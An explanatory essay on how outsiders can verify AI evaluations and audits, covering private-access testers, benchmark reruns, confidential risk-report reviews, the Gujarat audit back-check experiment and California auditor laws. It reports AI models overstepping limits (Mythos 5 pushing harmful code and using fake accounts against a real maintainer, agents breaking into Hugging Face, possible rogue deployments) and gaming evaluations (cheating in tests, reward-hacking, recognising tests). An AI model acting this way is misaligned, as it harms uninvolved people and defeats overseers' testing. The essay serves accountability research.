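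Common incidents can become rarer while the worst ones become more serious. Trout and colleagues contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025. If incidents per use fell by 80% and the average incident became ten times as harmful, total harm per use would double. Their index would still show a large improvement, because it counts a ruined holiday and a death as one incident each.

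Researchers could instead test ratings against common harms and hope that the results carry over. Gray Swan thinks they do, at least for cheating. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that models often learn to cheat in training and that this habit can be a major source of misalignment. It says the target rate of cheating should be very close to 0%, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day.

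*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* provides some experimental evidence that petty and serious cheating can be connected within one model. It describes a set of 8,993 tasks that varied in how much harm cheating would do. After researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks where the harm was minor, it cheated much more on serious ones. This doesn't show that the companies whose models cheat least on low-harm tasks are also the least likely to cause a catastrophe.

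Tests of everyday cheating by AI models may be a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. Customers notice this cheating and public trackers now rank companies on it, so companies have a commercial reason to train it out of their models. The risk of a catastrophe also depends on things these tests don't measure, such as how well a company guards its model weights and what it does with models it hasn't released.

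Near misses could help, because they are more common than disasters and more similar to them than petty cheating is. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries record near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. A simple count would have the same flaw as the incident databases, so it would test ratings fairly only if someone with access to every company looked for the near misses.

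## Evaluators who test models with private access

Incident databases and public tests cover only released products and reported events, but developers let a few evaluators test unreleased models and read internal documents. Outsiders can't repeat most of that work, but they can check parts of it and use the results to judge how far to trust the rest.

### What the testers see

The best-known evaluators with private access to models are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), METR and Apollo Research. METR measures what AI agents can do on their own and reviews companies' risk reports. Apollo looks for signs that a model deceives the people using or testing it.

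These evaluators often get access to a model before its release. UK AISI, for example, tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment. They may also get a version without the usual protections. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of GPT-5.5 could use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers who needed it could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This access can let testers find out what a model knows about weapons, for example, when asking the released version would mostly show how well it refuses.

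Some developers give evaluators access to more than the model. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards and unpublished details of the system that monitors users' requests. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. They also told METR how their staff used AI and how they monitored it.

### What developers control

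The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies how they had arranged outside tests of their best public model. Four of the five companies that answered had commissioned outside testing, and the table shows what they said about access and publication.

| Company | Deepest access any tester had | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model without refusal training or filters | Testers need approval to publish results from before release, and OpenAI has the final say on its system card |
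| Anthropic | No answer | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review, and Anthropic also writes its own summary |
| Google DeepMind | Model with safety filters off | Google DeepMind writes its own summary and has the final say |
| Meta | Model without refusal training or filters | No answer |

No company reported giving testers direct access to a model's weights or internal activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer), the deepest access on the survey's scale. The EU's Code of Practice lists activations among its examples of adequate access for outside evaluators.

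Developers also influence the timing. The two companies that said how long their testers had continuous access both reported more than two weeks but not more than three. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR did not test it directly because it was short of capacity and already working on a broader assessment with the company. The Frontier Model Forum says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. That may be sensible, but it leaves the decision with the company whose model is being tested.

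Money may also influence evaluators. OpenAI listed AISI, CAISI and METR as having no financial ties to it or material commercial dependency on it. It listed Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular only as having no governance ties, which suggests that it pays them. All its testers get free use of its models, which OpenAI doesn't regard as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says that the payments never depend on their conclusions.

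The developer may decide how serious a finding is. In the evidence for its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded that outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro chose their own methods, but Google DeepMind's staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. Google DeepMind didn't name those testers. In 2026 it named three testers, including Apollo. Meta named eight that year, though the December evidence had recorded nothing about outside testing there. Naming testers lets outsiders ask them whether a company's summary is fair, although a confidentiality agreement may stop the testers from answering.

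### Rerunning tests on models anyone can download

An evaluator's work is easiest to check when the model's weights are public, because rerunning the test doesn't require the developer's permission. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI and CAISI also jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability.

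CAISI is part of the US government, so a sceptic might suspect it of wanting American models to do better. Testing jointly with a British institute reduces that worry only a little, because a sceptic could suspect an ally of the same preference. A rerun by someone else would be better evidence, since everyone gets the same weights and the company can't change a copy that an outsider has already downloaded.

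A rerun could give a different answer even if neither side made a mistake. AISI has shown that giving an AI agent more computing power for each task changes its measured ability and how fast the best models appear to improve, so an outsider with a smaller computing budget might find a different gap. AISI also found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so the result also depends on how the evaluator treats tasks solved by cheating.

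Outsiders can rerun the comparison's tests on the open models but not on the closed ones, because they don't have the closed models without safeguards. If they use the public versions, the closed models may refuse some of the tasks and score too low, which would make the open models appear closer to the frontier than they are. Anyone checking AISI's figure of four to seven months would therefore have to rely on AISI's own results for the closed models.

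Joint testing also involves fewer independent checks than the number of participants suggests. Adan and colleagues examined the roles of all ten member institutes in three published exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and translated test data, but there is no record of it running a model. Its name on the report is evidence that the tasks were suitable, but not that anyone repeated the measurements.

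### Repeating a published score

Developers publish scores for closed models too, and anyone who can pay for access to a released model can rerun many of the tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reran GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had tested and compared its own result with the published one. The models were all released between 2023 and 2025.

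For each model, Epoch AI calculated

z = (developer's score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error

where the standard error measures the uncertainty in Epoch AI's score. If the developer's figure is accurate, z should fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. The last column below is 1.96 times the standard error, the smallest gap that the test would have flagged.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Gap needed for a flag |
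|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the gaps was large enough to be flagged, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. The result is stronger evidence against large exaggerations than small ones. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer that added three points to an accurate score would have avoided a flag roughly 70% to 85% of the time.

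Pooling the models gives a tighter limit on overstatement. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Among the other seven models, the developer's figure was higher for six, and the average gap was 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1.0. The data are therefore consistent with an average overstatement of anywhere from zero to about three points.

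Epoch AI acknowledges that it covered one benchmark and one model per developer, and that a bias in its own method would go unnoticed. It also describes how a developer could inflate a score without lying about any answer, by asking the model each question many times and submitting the most common answer. It found no sign that anyone had done this.

Safety results are harder to repeat. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model, along with the exact prompts and scoring rules, some of which may reveal dangerous information or trade secrets. Assessors usually repeat only the results that worry them most, such as a score just below a danger threshold. A small error matters most in these results, and the public can rarely repeat them.

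### Two accounts of the July 2026 test

Even when outsiders cannot repeat a test, two parties with different interests may describe the same event. In July 2026, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and left its internet access on, which was then its normal practice. In the worst case, the model submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

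UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed the episode in August. On October 23, UK AISI published a longer analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Anthropic published its own, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree on what happened and that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. AISI also admitted that its test had reached real people, and Anthropic called its model's conduct a severe form of dishonesty. Admissions like these are more credible than praise, because neither organisation gains by inventing them.

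Outsiders can also check whether the published numbers are consistent. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. *AI models used fake identities to target real people during testing* (Gökmen, 2026) gives AISI's total as ten cases in 122 tests, with the remaining cases involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves one case for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI acknowledged two unauthorised actions by the model. The figures are consistent if both actions happened in the same run, but only someone with the transcripts can confirm that.

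Both organisations then replayed the incident. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted models from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, while the rates for three other models ranged from 0% to 13%. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no part in the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not lower the attack rate. When asked directly, the model often agreed that attacking would do harm.

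Anthropic's figures suggest the problem is largely specific to Mythos 5. AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), found it most prominent in that model but also found similar results in models from several companies. These findings are compatible, since Anthropic's replays began from one point in one transcript and AISI's simulations covered more situations, but they would lead a regulator to different conclusions about which companies to watch.

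The organisations disagree openly about whether newer models behaved better because training improved or because the models recognised the test. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that someone was testing them. The training explanation would suit Anthropic, which sells those models.

Outsiders can't settle this by rerunning the test, because Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to approved organisations. They have to take the parties' word for the replay rates, the model's private reasoning and Anthropic's statement that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. The parties' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both worked from the transcripts of AISI's test, and an error in those transcripts would affect both accounts.

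### From checked cases to unchecked ones

If a developer's published scores pass a check, it seems reasonable to trust its other figures a little more. How much more depends on whether the check could have caught a false score. Suppose an outsider is 80% confident that a developer reports its scores accurately, and then checks one score with a standard error of 2.5 points. An accurate score passes 95% of the time.

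| If an inaccurate developer adds | Chance that its score passes | Confidence in the developer after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 87% | 81% |
| 5 points | 48% | 89% |
| 10 points | 2% | 99% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. For example, the middle row is (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.48), or about 89%. A pass is therefore good evidence against gross exaggeration but almost none against slight exaggeration.

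Even 99% confidence applies only to the kind of figure that the outsider checked. A developer that knows outsiders will rerun its GPQA score has a reason to report that score accurately, but that reason doesn't extend to figures nobody can rerun. A company also wants a high score on a science benchmark, whereas a high score on a test of whether its model can help make a weapon could delay the release. Epoch AI's check could detect exaggerated ability, but the worry about a weapons test is that a company may understate its model's ability by not trying hard to draw it out. A company also has much more to gain from an early launch than from two extra points on GPQA.

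AISI doesn't need DeepSeek's goodwill to test V4-Pro, because it can download the weights. It does need Anthropic's and OpenAI's goodwill, because it gets access to their unreleased models through voluntary agreements. A perfect record on open-weight models would show that AISI is competent, but not how it behaves when a harsh finding could make it lose access. The July incident is better evidence of that. AISI published a very unflattering account of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic published its own analysis alongside it.

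### Reviews of confidential risk reports

METR has published several reviews of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also had access to the unredacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6.

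METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any major field.

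Readers without private access can still judge the public argument in such a review, including whether a small survey supports a claim about catastrophic risk. METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can see what it said before Anthropic revised the report. METR also tries to mark the conclusions that depend on private evidence, which shows readers where they have to take its word.

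The METR update lists private evidence that readers can't see: a version of the sabotage report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers therefore can't tell whether the five passages weaken Anthropic's case or whether the answers were true. A second reviewer with the same access could find out, and some auditors face back-checks based on this idea.

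METR's assessment of four companies' internal AI agents gave it more independence, because the companies had no right to approve the final report. It concluded that agents in early 2026 could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR is open about the compromises it made to get that far:

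- Any company could leave without explanation before approving the use of its private information. A fifth company could therefore have joined and left, and readers would not know.
- Companies could remove or anonymise private information, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
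- It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

METR says its need for good working relationships influenced these choices. Its conclusions may still be right, but the report doesn't offer a way to check a scorecard's ranking of the four companies, because METR deliberately avoided comparing them.

These reviews also depend on someone requesting them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so at the time of the article.

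### Government tests with no published results

The US government's arrangement for testing models before release gives outsiders much less information. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, an executive order that June called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the same month the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lifting the restrictions at the end of June. Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

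In early August, the White House met the leading AI companies to discuss how the reviews would work. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders could see when a model was released or withdrawn, but those dates are poor evidence of how its review went. A model released a month late may have failed a test, been held until a tester was available, or needed more work.

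Evaluators can keep some material secret and still let outsiders partly check their work. Bank examiners' ratings are secret too, but supervisors publish studies of how well the ratings predict trouble. A redacted METR review at least gives a conclusion, reasons and a list of the evidence. Without any of these, a reader who hears that a model went through government review learns nothing about its safety, because they don't know what the government tested or what would have counted as a failure.

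### How much access an audit needs

Deeper access costs developers something, since it can expose trade secrets and personal data, so it is worth knowing what it buys. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by experiment. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied three resources. These were how far the probe could see into the model under audit, how many queries it could make, and how large the probe itself was. They then recorded how well each combination worked on three tasks:

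- Measuring unfairness. The probe estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers. More queries and a larger probe helped more than deeper access.
- Catching manipulation. The probe had to notice when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Here access to the model's internal layers was decisive.
- Detecting lies. The probe judged whether replies from four large language models were lies. Seeing one internal layer helped a great deal and seeing more added little. More data and a larger probe helped modestly.

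The fairness result follows from ordinary statistics. If a model approves about half of all applications and an auditor tries 50 from each group, the standard error of the difference in approval rates is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50), or 10 percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, it is one point. Seeing inside the model is a poor substitute for those extra queries, so the query caps that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reported to the Future of Life Institute could matter as much as the depth of access.

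The results on manipulation suggest that the access an auditor needs depends partly on whether the developer is honest. Outputs alone are often enough to measure an honest company's model, but an auditor who suspects the company of substituting answers needs to look inside the model. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

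These experiments are simpler than a real audit. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers, and the researchers already knew the right answers and used them to train the probes. The probes also had trouble with kinds of lies that were absent from their training data. For those, deeper access did not always help, although a larger probe did. Goyal and colleagues treat their results as a minimum, because a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources.

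Real investigations have sometimes had less access than the experiments suggest they needed. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any information that wasn't public. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

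METR has since asked for outside investigators to have much broader access, including being able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic agreed to wider terms for an inquiry into a separate set of incidents, in which a configuration error had connected its models to the open internet during tests. METR got eight weeks, with an option to extend, and could read transcripts from before and after the incidents. Anthropic also allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

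## Audits that rest on confidential evidence

An auditor with wide access to confidential evidence may still be dishonest or careless, and readers who can't see that evidence can't check the report against it. The best measure of how often such reports are false comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers sent second teams to measure factories' pollution after the auditors had left.

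### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit to the state's pollution regulator every year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors spent about a day at each factory in each of three seasons, took samples of wastewater and chimney gas, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The factory chose the auditor, agreed the price and paid for the audit.

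According to 3ie, which supported the research, neither the regulator nor the factories, auditors or civil society groups thought the system was working, although its rules looked strict. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, a team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. UNEP, the UN's environment agency, says the rules also limited the consultancy work auditors could do for factories they audited.

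This may be because factories paid too little for proper audits. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. People in the trade said a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000. At these prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported.

To check the accuracy of the reports, Duflo and colleagues hired engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, unannounced and close to the date of the auditor's visit. These repeat measurements are called back-checks. The table compares the auditors' readings with the back-checks for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, at factories under the ordinary system.

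| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the legal limit | 20% | 22% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made readings up, choosing numbers that showed a factory narrowly within the law. Factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day, which could explain part of the gap between the audits and the back-checks. But a day's cleaning would not put nearly three-quarters of all chimneys in the same narrow band just under the limit. Across all the pollutants, back-checks found 56% of readings within the limit, and the share auditors reported was 29 percentage points higher.

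The auditors' own reports showed the pile-up just under the limit, so the regulator could have become suspicious without a second measurement. Someone with enough AI audit results could look for the same pile-up just below a company's danger thresholds, although a dozen companies would produce few results.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues left about half of them in the old system and put the rest, chosen at random, into a new one for two years:

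- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and the factories had to accept them.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days after the visit. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

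Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, a fall of about 80%. But they still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% in back-checks.

Differences in quality between auditors do not explain the better results. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported higher pollution at the factories they had not chosen and could not lose as clients. When Duflo and colleagues compared audit reports with back-checks using only differences within each firm, the effect was in the same direction but smaller and no longer statistically significant.

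Higher pay alone is also an unlikely explanation. The new fee brought in about 21,000 rupees more than an ordinary audit, but an auditor who had been inventing readings would have had to spend about 26,000 more to take real ones. The auditor could instead have kept inventing them and kept the extra money.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at the factories. Factories in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. The worst polluters cut the most, with good reason, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest reports changed the factories' conduct because the regulator was ready to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten.

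Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, back-checks alone would be weak because auditors known for leniency would still win business, and random assignment without back-checks would leave room for bribes. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began. This is some evidence that the bonuses had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise that change.

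J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, considers it reasonable in its summary, *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, to expect similar results in other audit markets. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply elsewhere. The main difference for AI is that a chimney's emissions have a true value that any competent laboratory can measure, while only parts of an AI audit can be checked that way, such as whether a safety test gave the reported score or whether a monitoring system was switched on in March. Other parts, such as whether the company's evidence justifies releasing a model, are matters of judgment, and a second auditor can only show how much the two auditors agree.

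### Public signs of a bad financial audit

Regulators can order back-checks, but outsiders usually have to look for public signs that an audit was poor. Accounting researchers have used such signs for decades, and *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) tested 14 of them. It treated audits as bad if the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused the auditors of failings, which covered 141 companies, or if investors had sued the auditors and the court had not dismissed the case, which covered 153 more. It compared these with companies where the SEC or investors had pursued the managers but not the auditors.

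The six most common accusations ranged from gathering too little evidence (200 cases) to failing to understand the client's internal controls (106). For some of the 14 signs, the table shows how many of the six accusations each one predicted when Rajgopal and colleagues put all 14 into one equation.

| Public sign of a poor audit | Accusations it predicted, out of six |
|---|---|
| The client corrected its published accounts (a restatement) | 6 |
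| Audit fees were a small share of what the client paid the auditor | 5 |
| The auditor was not a specialist in the client's industry in that city | 5 |
| Reported profit differed widely from cash received | 1 |
| The client reported a suspiciously small profit | None, and all six were less common |

Researchers had long treated small profits as a sign of a weak audit, but in this test they were associated with stronger audits. A scorecard for AI auditors could rely on a similarly misleading indicator.

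Restatements did best, but they may have had an unfair advantage. Rajgopal and colleagues note that the SEC and investors' lawyers look into a company after some signal alerts them, and a restatement is an obvious signal. If restatements led to many of the accusations, then the accusations are not an independent test of restatements, a problem known as criterion contamination. A restatement also usually appears too late to warn anyone who relied on the original accounts.

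The share of a client's fees that pays for services other than the audit is more useful, because it can be known in advance. An auditor that earns most of its income from a client through other services has more to lose by upsetting that client. The same figure would be easy to publish for AI evaluators, who may also sell consulting or test design to the developers they evaluate.

Rajgopal and colleagues acknowledge that their outcome measure is weak. Nearly all the cases were settled, so nobody established whether the accusations were true, and the researchers couldn't rank them by severity. The SEC also seems less likely to pursue the largest audit firms, which would make those firms' audits look better than they are.

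The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has a better list of bad audits, but it is confidential. The PCAOB is a nonprofit that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. It inspects their work and publishes the faults it finds without naming the clients. Rajgopal and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Daniel Aobdia that used the PCAOB's private records to run a similar test. The PCAOB therefore holds the best outcome data on auditors, much as bank supervisors hold ratings that only they can study.

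### How many findings to recheck

Back-checks don't have to cover a whole audit. Suppose that 10% of an auditor's findings are false and a second team redoes 20 of them, chosen at random. The chance that any one of the 20 is true is 0.9, so the chance that all of them are true is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The chance of catching at least one false finding is therefore 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. In general:

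chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − share of findings that are false)^(number rechecked)

| Share of findings that are false | 5 rechecked | 20 rechecked | 50 rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |
| 29%, as in Gujarat | 82% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The formula assumes that the report contains many more findings than the team rechecks. If the report contains 100 findings, of which 10 are false, rechecking 20 different ones gives about a 90% chance of including at least one false finding, compared with the formula's 88%.

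Even if rechecks of 20 findings turn up no errors, as many as 14% of the report's findings could still be false, because a report with that error rate would pass about one time in 20. The second team may also fail to recognise a false finding when it checks one. If 10% of the findings are false and the team recognises a false one only half the time, its chance of catching at least one among the 20 falls from 88% to 64%.

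Sampling findings from every audit is particularly useful when there are few companies to audit. Suppose a state requires audits of eight AI developers, each by a different auditor and each with 100 findings. An inspector has the budget to redo 160 findings a year, the equivalent of 1.6 full audits. If the inspector repeats whole audits, a careless auditor has about a 20% chance of being picked. If the inspector redoes 20 findings from every audit, an auditor with 10 false findings has a 90% chance of being caught. The inspector can also use the 160 rechecks to estimate the reliability of the whole system to within a few percentage points, long before anyone could learn it from accidents.

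Rechecking a random sample of findings works less well against an auditor who falsifies only one decisive finding, such as whether a model falls below the threshold for helping to make a weapon. If 20 of 100 findings are rechecked, there is an 80% chance that the false one is not among them. The obvious remedy is to recheck every finding that a release depends on and sample the rest.

An AI back-check would also require the developer to keep a copy of the model and the exact test settings until the second team had finished. A factory's chimney is still there ten days later, but by then a developer may have updated the model, deleted the logs or changed the safeguards.

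### Four levels of assurance

Auditors can make findings only if they see enough evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would show readers how far they can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice, recommended as a baseline for advanced AI |
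| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and processes | Company-wide conclusions with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | That no deception significant enough to matter took place | Not yet feasible |

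Brundage and colleagues envision auditors having access not just to query a model but also to examine its internals, the training process, how the company allocates computing power, and records of decisions, and to interview staff. To protect secrets, a company could show some material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse material that is too sensitive to share, then report the result.

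Brundage and colleagues warn that even a long audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, hold extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically.

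The levels describe how hard it is for a company to fool its auditor. They don't measure whether the auditor reports honestly. In Gujarat, auditors could measure emissions directly by putting a probe into the chimney, but many reported invented numbers instead. An AAL-4 audit could fail in the same way if the auditor wanted to keep its client.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people observe waiting periods when they move between auditors and the companies they audit. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those companies. They also want public assessments of how good the audits are, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to revoke accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for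 organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, and would probably gain business from mandatory audits. That is a reason for some caution about their case for more auditing, but not about their case for policing auditors, which would place more demands on such organisations.

### California's two laws

On September 9, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors, and SB 813 allows the state to designate some of them as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes. The details below come from the enacted texts, as given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

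| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Anyone who audits AI systems' controls for compliance with California law | Auditors that want the state's designation |
| Start date | Registry open by January 1, 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not sell such audits | Application rules and criteria ready by January 1, 2028 |
| Payment by the audited company | Allowed, if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, but never dependent on the result |
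| Reporting | Auditor reports to the audited company | IVO reports yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding |
| Penalty | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General | Suspension or loss of designation |

Neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor, and SB 813 states this explicitly. But Illinois will require yearly audits starting in 2028, a year before California's registry must open.

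AB 1405 has useful rules on auditor independence. An auditor may not audit its own work or have a financial interest in the client beyond a reasonable fee. It may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the client in the previous 12 months in a role relevant to the audit's subject. Its report must list what it did not assess and any serious gaps in its access, and it must keep the supporting documents for ten years. It may not punish employees who report its misconduct to the state.

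The legislature weakened some provisions of AB 1405 before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting one while the audit is under way. The earlier version also required auditors to describe their procedures in enough detail for a third party to judge whether those procedures met industry standards, and to provide documents supporting any claim of accuracy. Under the enacted law, auditors need only name the standards they apply and describe the basis for their claims, and they may redact trade secrets. The shorter description will make it much harder for outsiders to tell a good auditor from a bad one.

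SB 813 changed even more before it was enacted. The original bill would have had the Attorney General choose private certifiers, and courts would have presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The version before the Assembly in July would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The enacted law has no commission and no presumption, and a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

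Supporters of the laws included several AI safety groups and the Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation that called the two bills complementary. Technology trade associations opposed SB 813. After the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that this was a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI said it preferred federal requirements but considered California's laws a step in the right direction.

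### Federal and other state proposals

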